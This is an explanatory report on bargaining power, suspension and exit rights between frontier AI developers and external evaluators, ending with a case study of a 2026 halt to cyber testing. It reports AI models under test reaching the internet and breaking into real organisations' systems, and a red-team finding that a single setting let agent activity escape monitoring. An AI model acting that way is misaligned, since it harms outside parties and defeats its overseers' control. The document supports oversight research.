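# Leverage and the right to suspend or leave in cooperation between AI developers and external evaluators

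## Who the parties are and how an evaluation can be stopped

Companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, let outside organisations test those models and sometimes inspect how the company manages risk. A few laws now require some form of outside audit, but private contracts still largely determine which evaluator a company admits, what that evaluator can see and how the arrangement ends. Either side can usually stop the evaluation, but it is much less clear how much that ability helps the weaker side, which is usually the evaluator.

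A developer is a company that builds a frontier model and controls access to it. An external evaluator is an organisation outside that company that tests the model or reviews the company's safety practices.

### The evaluators

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists at least nine outside testers for a single developer. They include nonprofits, commercial firms and government institutes. Their source of funding is the difference that matters most when they consider leaving an evaluation.

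METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the nonprofit that comes up most often in this field, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no funding from AI companies and no donations from frontier AI companies' employees, but the companies do give it large amounts of free model usage. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. A dispute with one developer would therefore not threaten its payroll. AVERI, an auditing organisation, has a similar policy. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), it refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts usage credits from six of the companies, including Anthropic,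 OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Commercial evaluators differ because the developer is their customer. Gray Swan's sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, advertises private red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and a pool of more than 15,000 people who attack models. If a firm like this stops working with a developer, it presumably loses revenue as well as access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

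Government institutes, mainly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, do not need a fee. Developers have sometimes given them unusually deep access. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave the UK institute prototypes of its safeguards, test models with the guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and access to its internal monitoring models.

### What each side wants

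A developer can test its own models and usually knows them better than any outsider does, but it cannot by itself give other people reason to believe what it says about them. Brundage and colleagues add that outside reviewers can catch a problem before it becomes a costly incident, and that their findings can reassure business customers, support a defence in court and help the developer bid for contracts.

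Companies, however, have reasons to keep information secret. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how evaluators who work inside a company may overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to the review. They may also find things the company would rather not publish, such as the failure of a monitoring system it had publicly praised. A court can also demand the records, as when a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach.

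Evaluators want access, the freedom to publish, and some influence on what the developer does next, and commercial evaluators also want income. Access comes first, because an evaluator without it has little to publish and little influence. METR wants much more than the ability to send a model questions. After a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face, METR asked that outside investigators be able to run the models involved and analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

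The list of model evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* gives some indication of how much an evaluator can do alone. Of fifteen entries between March 2023 and September 2026, METR marks twelve as partnerships and three as having no company involvement. All three concern models from DeepSeek or Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so that anyone with enough computing power can run them. An evaluator can therefore work without the developer, but it generally has to wait for the release and test what the public can reach.

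Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, offer a useful way to describe this dependence. They separate authority over an evaluation's design from authority over the resources it needs: computing power, data, funding and model access. They count a resource as under the evaluator's authority only if its provider cannot withdraw it at will. A philanthropic grant meets this test, while free credits from a developer meet it only in part. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, teams that designed their own tests but did not control the infrastructure never had more than partial independence. Those projects are quite unlike evaluations under contract with OpenAI, so the finding may not apply there. The coding rule does seem to apply to METR and AVERI, which own their budgets but borrow nearly everything else.

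Scarcity gives evaluators some leverage. Charnock and colleagues note that relatively few organisations are qualified to do the most demanding reviews. Brundage and colleagues stress that participation is voluntary, that only a few developers take part, and that evaluators rely on those developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Both observations seem right, and they have opposite effects on evaluators' leverage.

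### Four kinds of evaluation

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" to mean measuring or analysing the properties of a model or of the organisation running it, and "verification" to mean checking whether a specific claim is true. Engagements between developers and evaluators mix the two in different proportions.

In the most common kind of evaluation, the developer gives the evaluator access to a model through an interface, and the evaluator sends inputs and studies the outputs. The model is often one the developer has not yet released. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes this work as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods. The developer still decides which model the evaluator sees. When METR's predecessor tested GPT-4 before its release, it could not fine-tune the model (train it further to bring out hidden abilities), and it never had the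 final version. A developer can easily grant this kind of access and easily cut it off.

In a risk report, a developer describes how dangerous its models are and what protects against the danger. An evaluator reviewing the report assesses whether the reasoning is sound. METR has done this for Anthropic several times, most recently for two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. If the evaluator refuses, the developer still publishes the report, but without a second opinion.

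Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditors as those who verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. In practice, the word "audit" is used loosely. The same paper says that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025, but it counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of its four levels of assurance. MINT Lab reports that AVERI has since worked without payment on an audit involving Google DeepMind. METR once wanted to avoid the label altogether, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that nobody should regard its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits.

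Embedded assessments differ from others in the access they give evaluators, which is roughly what an employee doing similar work would have. Evaluators can use internal systems and documents and talk to staff, usually from a desk in the developer's offices. An embedded team could carry out an audit or something much narrower. In March 2026 one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. One of the flaws they found was a single software setting that, when changed, relabelled an agent's activity so that the monitoring mostly missed it. Charnock and colleagues report that METR called this "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Questioning a model through an interface, however extensively, would probably not have revealed it. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation,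 have since done embedded work at OpenAI.

With this deeper access, both sides probably lose more if the cooperation ends. The developer has vetted the evaluator's people, issued them laptops and assigned staff to help them. The evaluator has spent weeks learning systems that exist nowhere else, and that knowledge is much less useful once the evaluator loses access.

### Four ways of stopping

Cooperation can fail to start because one side refuses. It can pause under a suspension right, which lets a party temporarily halt work or access while the agreement stays in force. It can end early under a termination right, either for a stated cause or "for convenience", meaning without a reason. The agreement can also expire without being renewed. Brundage and colleagues describe the contracts as bespoke and confidential, so the immediate losses below, especially those from termination, are inferences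 from how the engagements work.

| How it stops | Who can do it | What the evaluator loses at once | What the developer loses at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal at the start | Either side, by not agreeing | Access to that model or system, and any fee | An outside opinion; the release can go ahead |
| Suspension | The developer, by cutting access; the evaluator, by stopping work if the terms allow | Testing time, perhaps until after the release | Findings during the pause |
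| Termination | Whichever side holds the right | Access, unfinished work and possibly the chance to publish | The finished report and the staff time already spent |
| Non-renewal | Either side, by letting the term run out | Future access, and much of the value of what it learned about the systems | Continuity; a new evaluator has to start from scratch |

The easiest way for a developer to stop an evaluation is to refuse it, and it can do so even after a serious incident. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams write that, as far as they know, the only people to examine the Hugging Face incident "did so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". An evaluator can also refuse, but this affects the developer less if others can do the same work. The Future of Life Institute lists at least four organisations that cover biological risks, but only METR for rogue replication, in which a model copies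 itself and keeps running outside its developer's control.

Outsiders have difficulty telling whether a developer suspended an evaluator for a good reason or a bad one. Charnock and colleagues recommend procedures for quickly revoking an evaluator's access, so that developers can respond to misuse. But a developer could use the same procedures to end an awkward line of questioning. This is one reason Charnock and colleagues want both sides to agree on access rights beforehand, and want developers to give reasons when they turn down a request. Researchers without a contract have less protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that AI companies often block safety research through their terms of service or suspend researchers who report flaws.

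The main question about termination is what each side may still say afterwards. Charnock and colleagues discuss exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication, in one version leaving the public with only the purpose and dates of the engagement. Such clauses might persuade a nervous company to take part, but they also let it suppress bad findings, and the paper ultimately calls for guarantees that developers cannot block publication. An evaluator that leaves may have no comparable protection. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right to reveal its findings to anyone outside the companies. If it had left in protest, it could not have told the public what it had found, so leaving would have put little pressure on anyone.

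Non-renewal is even less visible, because a developer with no obligation to renew does not have to explain why it stopped. METR's March 2026 work at Anthropic was a one-off with a follow-up only tentatively planned, so no promise would have been broken if the follow-up had not happened. Charnock and colleagues worry that under one-off arrangements developers will invite scrutiny when they expect favorable results.

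### Leaving is different from blocking a release

An evaluator that leaves withdraws its own work, but it can block a release only if the developer needs its approval to ship the model. People sometimes confuse the two, perhaps because "pre-deployment testing" sounds like a test that a model must pass before release.

A search found no voluntary arrangement that gives an evaluator such a veto. Most contracts are secret, so one may exist, but the public evidence suggests otherwise. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says there was no formal expectation that the results of the GPT-4 and Claude pilots would inform deployment decisions. Charnock and colleagues, who want much stronger arrangements than today's, consider four ways to handle a serious concern, all of which leave the decision to someone other than the evaluator: no formal procedure, a report to a senior employee responsible for safety,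 a report to the board or a similar body, and a report to government.

Proposals for a power to halt AI models give it to the government. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* (2026) describes a proposed "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let federal authorities halt models. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* notes that California's new laws on independent verification and on registering AI auditors contain no kill-switch requirement for developers.

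An evaluator without a veto can still change what a developer does. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American institutes found safety problems that developers addressed before release. Anthropic took less than a day to fix one monitoring bug that METR had found, although METR's public report describes no formal procedure for what would happen if Anthropic declined to fix a problem. But this influence depends on working with the developer and finding problems it wants to know about, so an evaluator that leaves loses it.

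The right to leave gives an evaluator leverage only if the developer would lose something by its departure. A developer that badly needs a particular evaluator's name on a report might accept wider access or freer publication to keep it, and the evaluator might never have to carry out the threat. If the developer can release on schedule and use another evaluator, the one that leaves gives up its access and gets nothing in return. Both sides can see this before they sign. It remains an open question whether the right to leave changes the terms they agree on, or whether evaluators would usually lose too much by using it.

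## When a right to leave gives bargaining power

When a developer and an evaluator negotiate, they are dividing the benefits of working together. The split depends partly on what each would have without a deal. In economic theory, the main result about leaving is that an alternative worse than the deal on offer usually adds nothing to a party's share, even if it is much better than having no alternative.

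### Splitting the gains

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how two people would share the gains from cooperation if both were rational, equally good at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He set out conditions for a reasonable answer. The two should not settle for one deal when another would make both better off. If their positions are identical, they should gain equally. Removing deals they would not have chosen should not change their choice. The answer should not depend on the units used to measure each person's preferences. Nash proved that the only rule that meets these conditions is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of the two people's gains over what they would have without cooperating.

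For a developer and an evaluator, let V be the total value of cooperating, x the developer's share and y the evaluator's share. Let a be the developer's stall payoff, meaning what it gets while cooperation is on hold and the two sides have no agreement, and let b be the evaluator's stall payoff. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible pair of shares, with x at least a and y at least b, that maximises

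(x − a) × (y − b).

If the parties can move value freely between them, so that x + y = V, this product is largest when both gains are equal. Each party gets its stall payoff plus half of what remains:

x = a + (V − a − b)/2

y = b + (V − a − b)/2

Suppose that cooperation is worth 10 units, the developer's stall payoff is 4 and the evaluator's is 1. (The payoffs in this and all the developer–evaluator examples below are invented.) Subtracting the stall payoffs leaves 5 units. Each side gets half of these on top of its stall payoff, so the developer ends up with 6.5 and the evaluator with 3.5. The product of their gains is 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25, and moving half a unit from either side to the other would reduce it to 6.

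The evaluator can improve its share by raising its own stall payoff or lowering the developer's. If a donor covers the evaluator's salaries during a pause and its stall payoff rises to 3, only 3 units remain to split, and the developer gets 5.5 and the evaluator 4.5. If instead an important customer refuses to sign without the evaluator's report and the developer's stall payoff falls to 2, 7 units remain and the shares are again 5.5 and 4.5. The results match because the evaluator's share is half of V − a + b, so for a given V only the gap between the two stall payoffs matters. A stoppage therefore helps the evaluator only if it hurts the developer more, and one that took 2 units from both sides would leave the shares at 6.5 and 3.5.

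*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys later models of the haggling itself, which Nash did not describe. Two sides take turns making offers, and every rejection causes a delay. If both are equally patient and offers come quickly, they split the gains about equally, as in Nash's solution. A less patient side gets less. For example, if each week's delay reduces the evaluator's eventual gain by 3 percent and the developer's by 1 percent, the developer would take three-quarters of the 5 units, for a total of 7.75, and leave the evaluator with 2.25. In a version where each round of delay subtracts a fixed amount from each side's gain, the side that loses less per round takes all or nearly all of the gains. A nonprofit with a year's salaries in the bank might be more patient than a company with a launch date, but a small firm waiting for its fee probably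 isn't.

### Why a poor alternative adds nothing

When two sides fail to agree, they might keep arguing, an outside event might end the talks, or one side might leave and do something else. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, connected Nash's solution to models of back-and-forth bargaining in which the pressure to agree comes either from impatience or from the risk that talks collapse. The source of the pressure determines which numbers belong in Nash's formula. For a wage dispute during a strike, the survey by Binmore and colleagues uses what the workers and the firm each get while the strike lasts.

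A party's outside option is what it would get by leaving for good, and it sets a minimum on what the party gets from the bargain. If the outside option is worth less than the share the party would get anyway, it has no effect. If it is worth more, the other side has to match it and keeps the remainder. Economists call this the outside option principle.

In the original example, suppose the evaluator could leave and get 2 elsewhere. It already gets 3.5, so it would lose 1.5 by leaving. The developer knows this and can ignore the threat. Now suppose the evaluator could get 5 elsewhere. It would leave rather than accept 3.5. The developer would rather give it 5 and keep 5 than fall back on 4, so the evaluator's share rises to 5, but no further.

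The two cases differ in whether the threat is credible. Following the economist Thomas Schelling, Binmore and colleagues treat a threat as empty unless carrying it out would be in the interest of the party that made it. An evaluator's threat to leave over a publication clause has little force if everyone can see that the evaluator would regret leaving.

It is tempting to put the outside option into Nash's formula as though it were a stall payoff. Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, found legal scholars making this mistake in several articles. In the example, the mistake makes an evaluator's alternatives look more valuable than they are:

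| What the evaluator could get elsewhere | Its share if this counts as a stall payoff (the mistake) | Its share under the outside option principle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 5 |

The principle has some experimental support. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) compared the two predictions in *An Outside Option Experiment* and found that the outside option principle performed well against the conventional one. Wickelgren adds that the participants were students at the London School of Economics with no previous exposure to bargaining theory, so the principle doesn't seem to require people who have read the theory. However, students in an experiment are in a very different situation from a company negotiating with a safety organisation.

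This depends on the other side having the chance to make a last offer before the party leaves. Shaked found that if a party can leave as soon as the other side rejects its offer, several outcomes are possible, including some in which an ultimatum works. Wickelgren thinks a last offer is nearly always possible in legal disputes, because going to court takes time. The same is probably true of evaluations, since a developer can make an offer before the evaluator has finished withdrawing. Binmore and colleagues also acknowledge in their survey that Harsanyi and Selten reached strikingly different conclusions from a somewhat different model.

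### How suspension differs from termination

How a threat works depends partly on whether the two sides can still bargain after one of them carries it out. Wickelgren uses the example of a woman selling her house. She can live in the house while she negotiates, so the benefit of living there works like a stall payoff. If she sells to a second buyer, she can no longer negotiate with the first, so the second buyer's bid is an outside option.

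During a suspension, the parties can still talk, and each gains or loses something every week until they settle, so suspending changes their stall payoffs. Developers can also use suspension to their advantage. If a developer cuts off access without losing anything itself, and the evaluator's stall payoff falls from 1 to 0, the split moves to 7 and 3. Termination ends the bargaining, so a threat to terminate only has an effect if the party making it would do better elsewhere.

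The difference can be large. In a case that Wickelgren discusses, based loosely on a real dispute in Oklahoma, a mining company has promised to restore a farmer's topsoil. Restoration would cost the company $30,000 but is worth only $8,000 to the farmer. An equal split of the $22,000 saved by not restoring the soil would give the farmer $19,000 for releasing the company from its promise. But the company can restore the soil only once, and afterwards there is nothing left to negotiate, so if the farmer insists on restoration he gets only the $8,000 it is worth to him. The company therefore never has to offer him more than that. Under a contract for monthly coal deliveries, by contrast, a party can insist on this month's delivery while negotiating an end to the contract, so the threat does change the split.

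An evaluator that monitors a developer's systems all year can suspend its work for a month and still have about as much left to do as before. But in a three-week test before a release, every lost day reduces what the evaluator can find, and once the model is out, the suspension has effectively become a termination.

### Whether the release waits for the report

How much a suspension hurts a developer depends mostly on whether it can release the model without the report. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, the last saved version of a model, shortly before its public release. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) says that developers have reportedly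 demanded extremely short turnaround times.

Under those conditions, if an evaluator stops work on Tuesday, the developer may still ship the model on Friday. The developer's stall payoff stays at 4, but the evaluator's might fall from 1 to 0 because it would permanently lose the chance to test the model before release. Suspending work would then weaken the evaluator's bargaining position and reduce its share from 3.5 to 3.

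A law, a customer's contract or the developer's own board could require a report before release, and each week of delay would then worsen the developer's position. If the developer's stall payoff fell to 0 while the evaluator's stayed at 1, the developer would get 4.5 and the evaluator 5.5. The evaluator would now have the larger share, even though it had found no new funding or clients.

A public promise is a weaker version of such a requirement. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators and give them access to models before deployment. Releasing a model without the evaluators would at least embarrass the developer. But if the embarrassment lowered the developer's stall payoff from 4 to 3.5, the evaluator would gain only a quarter of a unit.

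### What makes leaving a weak threat

Termination ends the whole cooperation, while many disputes are about a single redaction or missing document. Suppose the developer can insist on a redaction that reduces the evaluator's share from 3.5 to 3, and the evaluator's only possible response is to leave. The evaluator stays, because it could get only 2 elsewhere. The developer can keep adding redactions until the evaluator's share is down to 2, and at no step would the evaluator have been better off leaving.

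Rivals weaken an evaluator's bargaining position because they give the developer outside options too. If the developer could bring in another evaluator and end up with 7.5, it would no longer accept 6.5, and the original evaluator would have to settle for 2.5. Kalkar and colleagues worry about companies shopping around, since this gives evaluators a reason to be lenient in the hope of repeat business. The survey by Binmore and colleagues describes an extreme case, in which a seller has one indivisible good and two buyers value it equally. In the standard cooperative solution, the price equals the buyers' full valuation, so the successful buyer gains nothing from the purchase. A developer with room for one outside team is in the seller's position if two equally keen evaluators want the place, and competition between them can leave the chosen evaluator with no gain.

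An evaluator that leaves may also lose the chance to work with the same developer again, and perhaps with others, and there are only a few frontier developers. Kalkar and colleagues note that the pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff, so leaving may be socially awkward. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research accepted terms at OpenAI that did not let them independently disclose redactions, which they could do in some earlier evaluations. They said they expected greater transparency in future. This doesn't show that they considered leaving, but an evaluator that expects better terms next time has a reason to complete the current evaluation.

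Evaluators that care about safety would also find it harder to leave than firms that only wanted the fee, because the public might then never learn about the flaws they would have found. However, if a developer controlled a report so tightly that it would mislead readers, a conscientious evaluator might decide that no report was better, and would then have little reason to stay.

### Investments that lose their value

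An embedded evaluator's knowledge of one developer's systems is of little use elsewhere, which exposes the evaluator to what economists call the hold-up problem. This problem arises when one party makes an investment that is valuable only within one relationship, and the other party then bargains for better terms, knowing the first cannot recover the investment.

Suppose the evaluator in the original example must spend 3 units on preparation. If the two sides agree on terms beforehand, they can subtract those 3 units from the value of cooperation. That leaves 7, which is 2 more than the combined stall payoffs, so the developer gets 5 and the evaluator gets 2. If they bargain after the evaluator has prepared, the 3 units are gone whether or not they reach a deal. The developer then gets 6.5 and the evaluator 3.5, as before. After subtracting its preparation, the evaluator has 0.5, less than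 the stall payoff of 1 it would have kept by staying away. An evaluator that expects this will refuse the job or prepare less thoroughly, even though a proper evaluation would have benefited both sides.

This makes it risky for an evaluator to start work before publication terms are settled, or under a contract that lets the developer reopen them later. Developers face some of the same risk because they also invest staff time in the arrangement. An evaluator could take advantage of this by threatening to leave just before the developer needs the report, although the evaluator also has the most unfinished work to lose at that point.

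### What makes the threat credible

Money from someone other than the developer, such as the donations METR receives, raises the evaluator's stall payoff. Kalkar and colleagues propose a broader arrangement in which the law would require companies to pay into a fund, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. A developer could then no longer put pressure on an evaluator by withholding its fee. But the fund might not help much during a stoppage, because payment would follow milestones such as the end of data collection, which an evaluator that has stopped work doesn't reach.

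Other clients can support an evaluator during a pause and provide work after a termination. But they strengthen its threat to terminate only if leaving would let it take on work that it could not do alongside the disputed contract. By the outside option principle, even this extra work has no effect until it is worth more than the deal.

Developers may also limit which clients an evaluator can take. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026) cites a person familiar with talks between evaluators and the developers Anthropic and OpenAI. One measure under discussion would prevent evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The aim of keeping trade secrets from rivals is reasonable, but the rule would also remove some of the alternatives that make it possible for an evaluator to leave.

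Evaluators would be in a stronger position if they acted together. If every qualified evaluator refused the same clause, the developer in the example would lose its outside option of 7.5, and the evaluator's share would rise from 2.5 back to 3.5. There are small signs of coordination, such as an open letter mentioned in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. But signing a letter is much easier than turning down work, and a single capable evaluator that accepted the clause could undo a joint refusal. Commercial firms would also need to check competition law before agreeing to refuse a customer together. Brundage and colleagues recommend standardised terms of engagement that would prevent companies from shopping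 for favourable auditors. Such terms might achieve much the same thing without any evaluator having to refuse work.

### Leaving with and without an explanation

An evaluator that explains publicly why it left can hurt the developer even when a replacement is available, because people reading the replacement's report would know that another evaluator had refused to continue. In the example, the developer would get 7.5 with a replacement. If the explanation reduced that to anything below 6.5, the developer would do better by settling with the original evaluator, and the replacement would no longer affect the bargain.

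When a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse, people can leave, or they can complain and try to change it. The economist Albert Hirschman (1970) called these options exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, and argued that complaints carry more weight when the people making them could leave. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most about quality may go first and stop pressing for improvement. One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, which served its customers badly and lost many of them to lorries. Its managers could rely on public money, so the lost business did not worry them much, and the customers most likely to complain had gone.

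A developer that loses an evaluator is in a similar position to those managers. Its revenue probably stays about the same, and it no longer faces a well-informed critic. Leaving quietly therefore achieves little, but confidentiality terms like those in METR's early work may make it hard to leave publicly. Reuters saw a contract with language that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

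Hirschman also discussed boycotts, in which customers leave but promise to return if the firm changes its behaviour. An evaluator's suspension closely resembles a boycott. Loyalty, his term for an attachment that makes people slow to leave, can also help because it gives complaints time to work. It helps much less if the other side believes the loyal party will never leave.

Some agreements let an evaluator complain in public without leaving. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo Research on the terms of its November 2026 agreement with OpenAI. Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo gives up far less by making such a statement than by leaving,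 and it can make one every time the problem arises. Such statements are therefore better suited to disputes over single findings, where a threat to leave would be hard to believe.

### What the model leaves out

The equal split assumes that the parties can transfer value freely, usually as money. Nash also considered barter. In his example, Bill and Jack trade small possessions, and in the solution Bill gains 12 units and Jack 5, each on his own scale. An evaluator that takes no money from developers is also bartering, mostly over access, time and publication rights. Some of these are hard to divide. A report either comes out before the release or it doesn't, for example, so the parties may have no way to transfer a small amount of value from one to the other.

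Nash also assumed that each side knows the other's preferences. In practice the evaluator may have to guess the developer's release schedule and how badly it needs the report, and the developer may not know how good the evaluator's alternatives are. Suppose the developer thinks the evaluator is equally likely to have an outside option of 2 or 5, and is choosing between an offer of 3.5 and a safe offer of 5. If the evaluator's departure would leave the developer with 4, the lower offer is worth an average of 5.25 to the developer, against 5 for the safe one. It therefore makes the lower offer, and half the time it loses an evaluator it would have preferred to keep by offering 5. If a departure would leave it with only 3, the lower offer is worth 4.75, so it offers 5, and even an evaluator with an outside option of 2 gets 5. Wickelgren makes a similar point about lawsuits, where a defendant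 unsure of the plaintiff's valuation may offer extra to avoid a refusal. An evaluator with poor alternatives may therefore do better by not revealing them.

Two-party models also leave out governments, customers and rival evaluators that negotiate at the same time. Adding them makes outcomes much harder to predict. The survey by Binmore and colleagues describes a three-player version of the alternating-offers game in which any division can be an equilibrium if the players are patient enough.

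Reputation may be the most important omission, because most evaluators expect to negotiate again. Suppose an evaluator loses 1.5 units by leaving today, but leaving convinces developers that it will do what it says, and this adds 1 unit to its share in each of its next two engagements. Leaving would then be worthwhile, even though it would be a mistake in a single negotiation. Leaving could also backfire if developers conclude that the evaluator is difficult and invite someone else. Developers have reputations too, and other evaluators may ask for stricter terms from a developer that has treated one badly. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether other evaluators and developers learn why the evaluator left.

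## Anthropic's suspension of outside cyber testing in July and August 2026

On 23 July 2026 Anthropic stopped all tests of its models' hacking ability, including those involving outside evaluators, after finding signs that models under test had reached the public internet. The next day it confirmed that the models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The suspension is the clearest public example of a developer halting outside evaluation and then setting the terms for resuming it.

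### How the halt began

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, a commercial evaluator, had built the networks. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. The models also ran without the filters that block hacking requests in Anthropic's products, because the aim was to measure what the underlying model could do.

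After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs for similar cases and found six in which a model had attacked real systems. In September it reported a seventh, from January, which the first search had missed.

Anthropic probably decided on the halt without consulting Irregular, since it stopped the tests on a Thursday and notified Irregular of the incidents the following Monday. Neither company has said which contract term, if any, Anthropic relied on. Anthropic may not have needed one, since it controlled access to the models. The two companies then investigated together, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* contains no complaint about the halt. Irregular writes that it disabled the affected test after working with a customer on the problem.

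It is less clear which other evaluators had to stop, because Anthropic's two accounts differ on the halt's scope and neither lists the evaluators affected. The first account describes a halt to "all cyber evaluations", but *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, limits the external pause to models Anthropic had not yet released. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was still running cyber tests on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in the last week of July. Anthropic had already released that model to selected customers, which may be why the halt did not cover it.

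The length of the halt is also uncertain. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that external tests had resumed but gave no date, so the pause lasted 39 days at most. Reuters put it at "several weeks", a phrase Anthropic used for a separate pause in training. Anthropic said only that the pause in its in-house tests was brief.

### What evaluators had to accept

Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. In September it described these as requirements for partners. The right-hand column below is an inference from how the tests work.

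| Area | What Anthropic expects | What it may cost the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Run tests in a sealed environment that connects only to the model, and check the seal before every evaluation | Realism, since real attackers use the internet |
| Exceptions for internet access | Work out with Anthropic whether they can reliably detect and halt runs that go out of bounds | Some control over the design of the test |
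| Advance checks | Have the model try to escape the environment under close human supervision, and confirm that the task has a solution | Time |
| Instructions | Tell the model which targets and actions it may and may not attempt | Very little |
| Monitoring | Follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the test, and end any run that goes out of bounds | Staff time and software |

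A careful evaluator would probably have done much of this anyway. After its own incident in July, AISI announced tighter network controls, live monitoring and extra checks that its tasks were solvable. Anthropic wrote that it follows the same practices in its own tests.

Long advance checks could still use up much of the time available for evaluation unless Anthropic provides models earlier. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests, and each run involved in the incidents took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

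The rule on internet access matters more for an evaluator's independence. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic. An evaluator that shares this view now has to settle the matter with Anthropic before testing an unreleased model, and Anthropic has not explained how the two would resolve a disagreement. Anthropic plans to consult its partners as it refines the practices, but it has not said whether any of them helped write the first version or refused it.

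### The case for stopping without asking

The people at risk had no part in the testing and could not have asked for a halt. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account. Anthropic had stopped the tests on the day it found suspicious transcripts, before it had identified all the incidents. If it had needed to wait for evaluators' consent, or for proof of a break-in, more models might have attacked real systems.

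Events at AISI suggest that the halt may have been too narrow. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 test runs. In ten of them, models took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, and dated the behaviour to 25–28 July. By then, Anthropic had halted its own tests but had not yet told the public why. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so its situation differed from Irregular's, but a warning on 23 July might have led it to reconsider. Neither AISI's summary nor Anthropic's posts mention such a warning.

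Evaluators also need to be able to stop quickly, because either side may be the first to notice a danger. AISI's security staff noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July, and within an hour AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines involved.

The danger to outsiders is a stronger argument for letting one side suspend testing than for letting it decide when and how to restart. Once testing stops, that danger ends, and the developer has time to consult evaluators about new conditions.

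### What the halt cost each side

Anthropic kept releasing models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which reports its safety tests, is dated 24 July, one day after the halt began. On 1 September, the day after announcing that outside testing had resumed, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It may have wanted to release them sooner, but there is no public sign that it delayed them to wait for outside cyber tests.

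The main loss seems to have been outside evidence about Mythos 5.1. The security company NeuralTrust notes that Anthropic's publication on Opus 5 included results on Irregular's tests and findings from AISI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no cyber results from either organisation and does not explain their absence. Anthropic measured Mythos 5.1's hacking ability itself, partly with tests that outside researchers had helped design, and judged it the strongest of any model it had released.

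Other outside testing took place. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get around the safeguards on Fable 5.1, and two other firms also attacked them. METR had ten business days of access to assess how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. But these tests did not replace an outside measurement of the model's hacking ability with its safeguards off, which is the kind of work Anthropic had suspended. Anthropic writes that outside testers' findings contribute to its launch decisions, but it evidently did not require findings of this kind before release.

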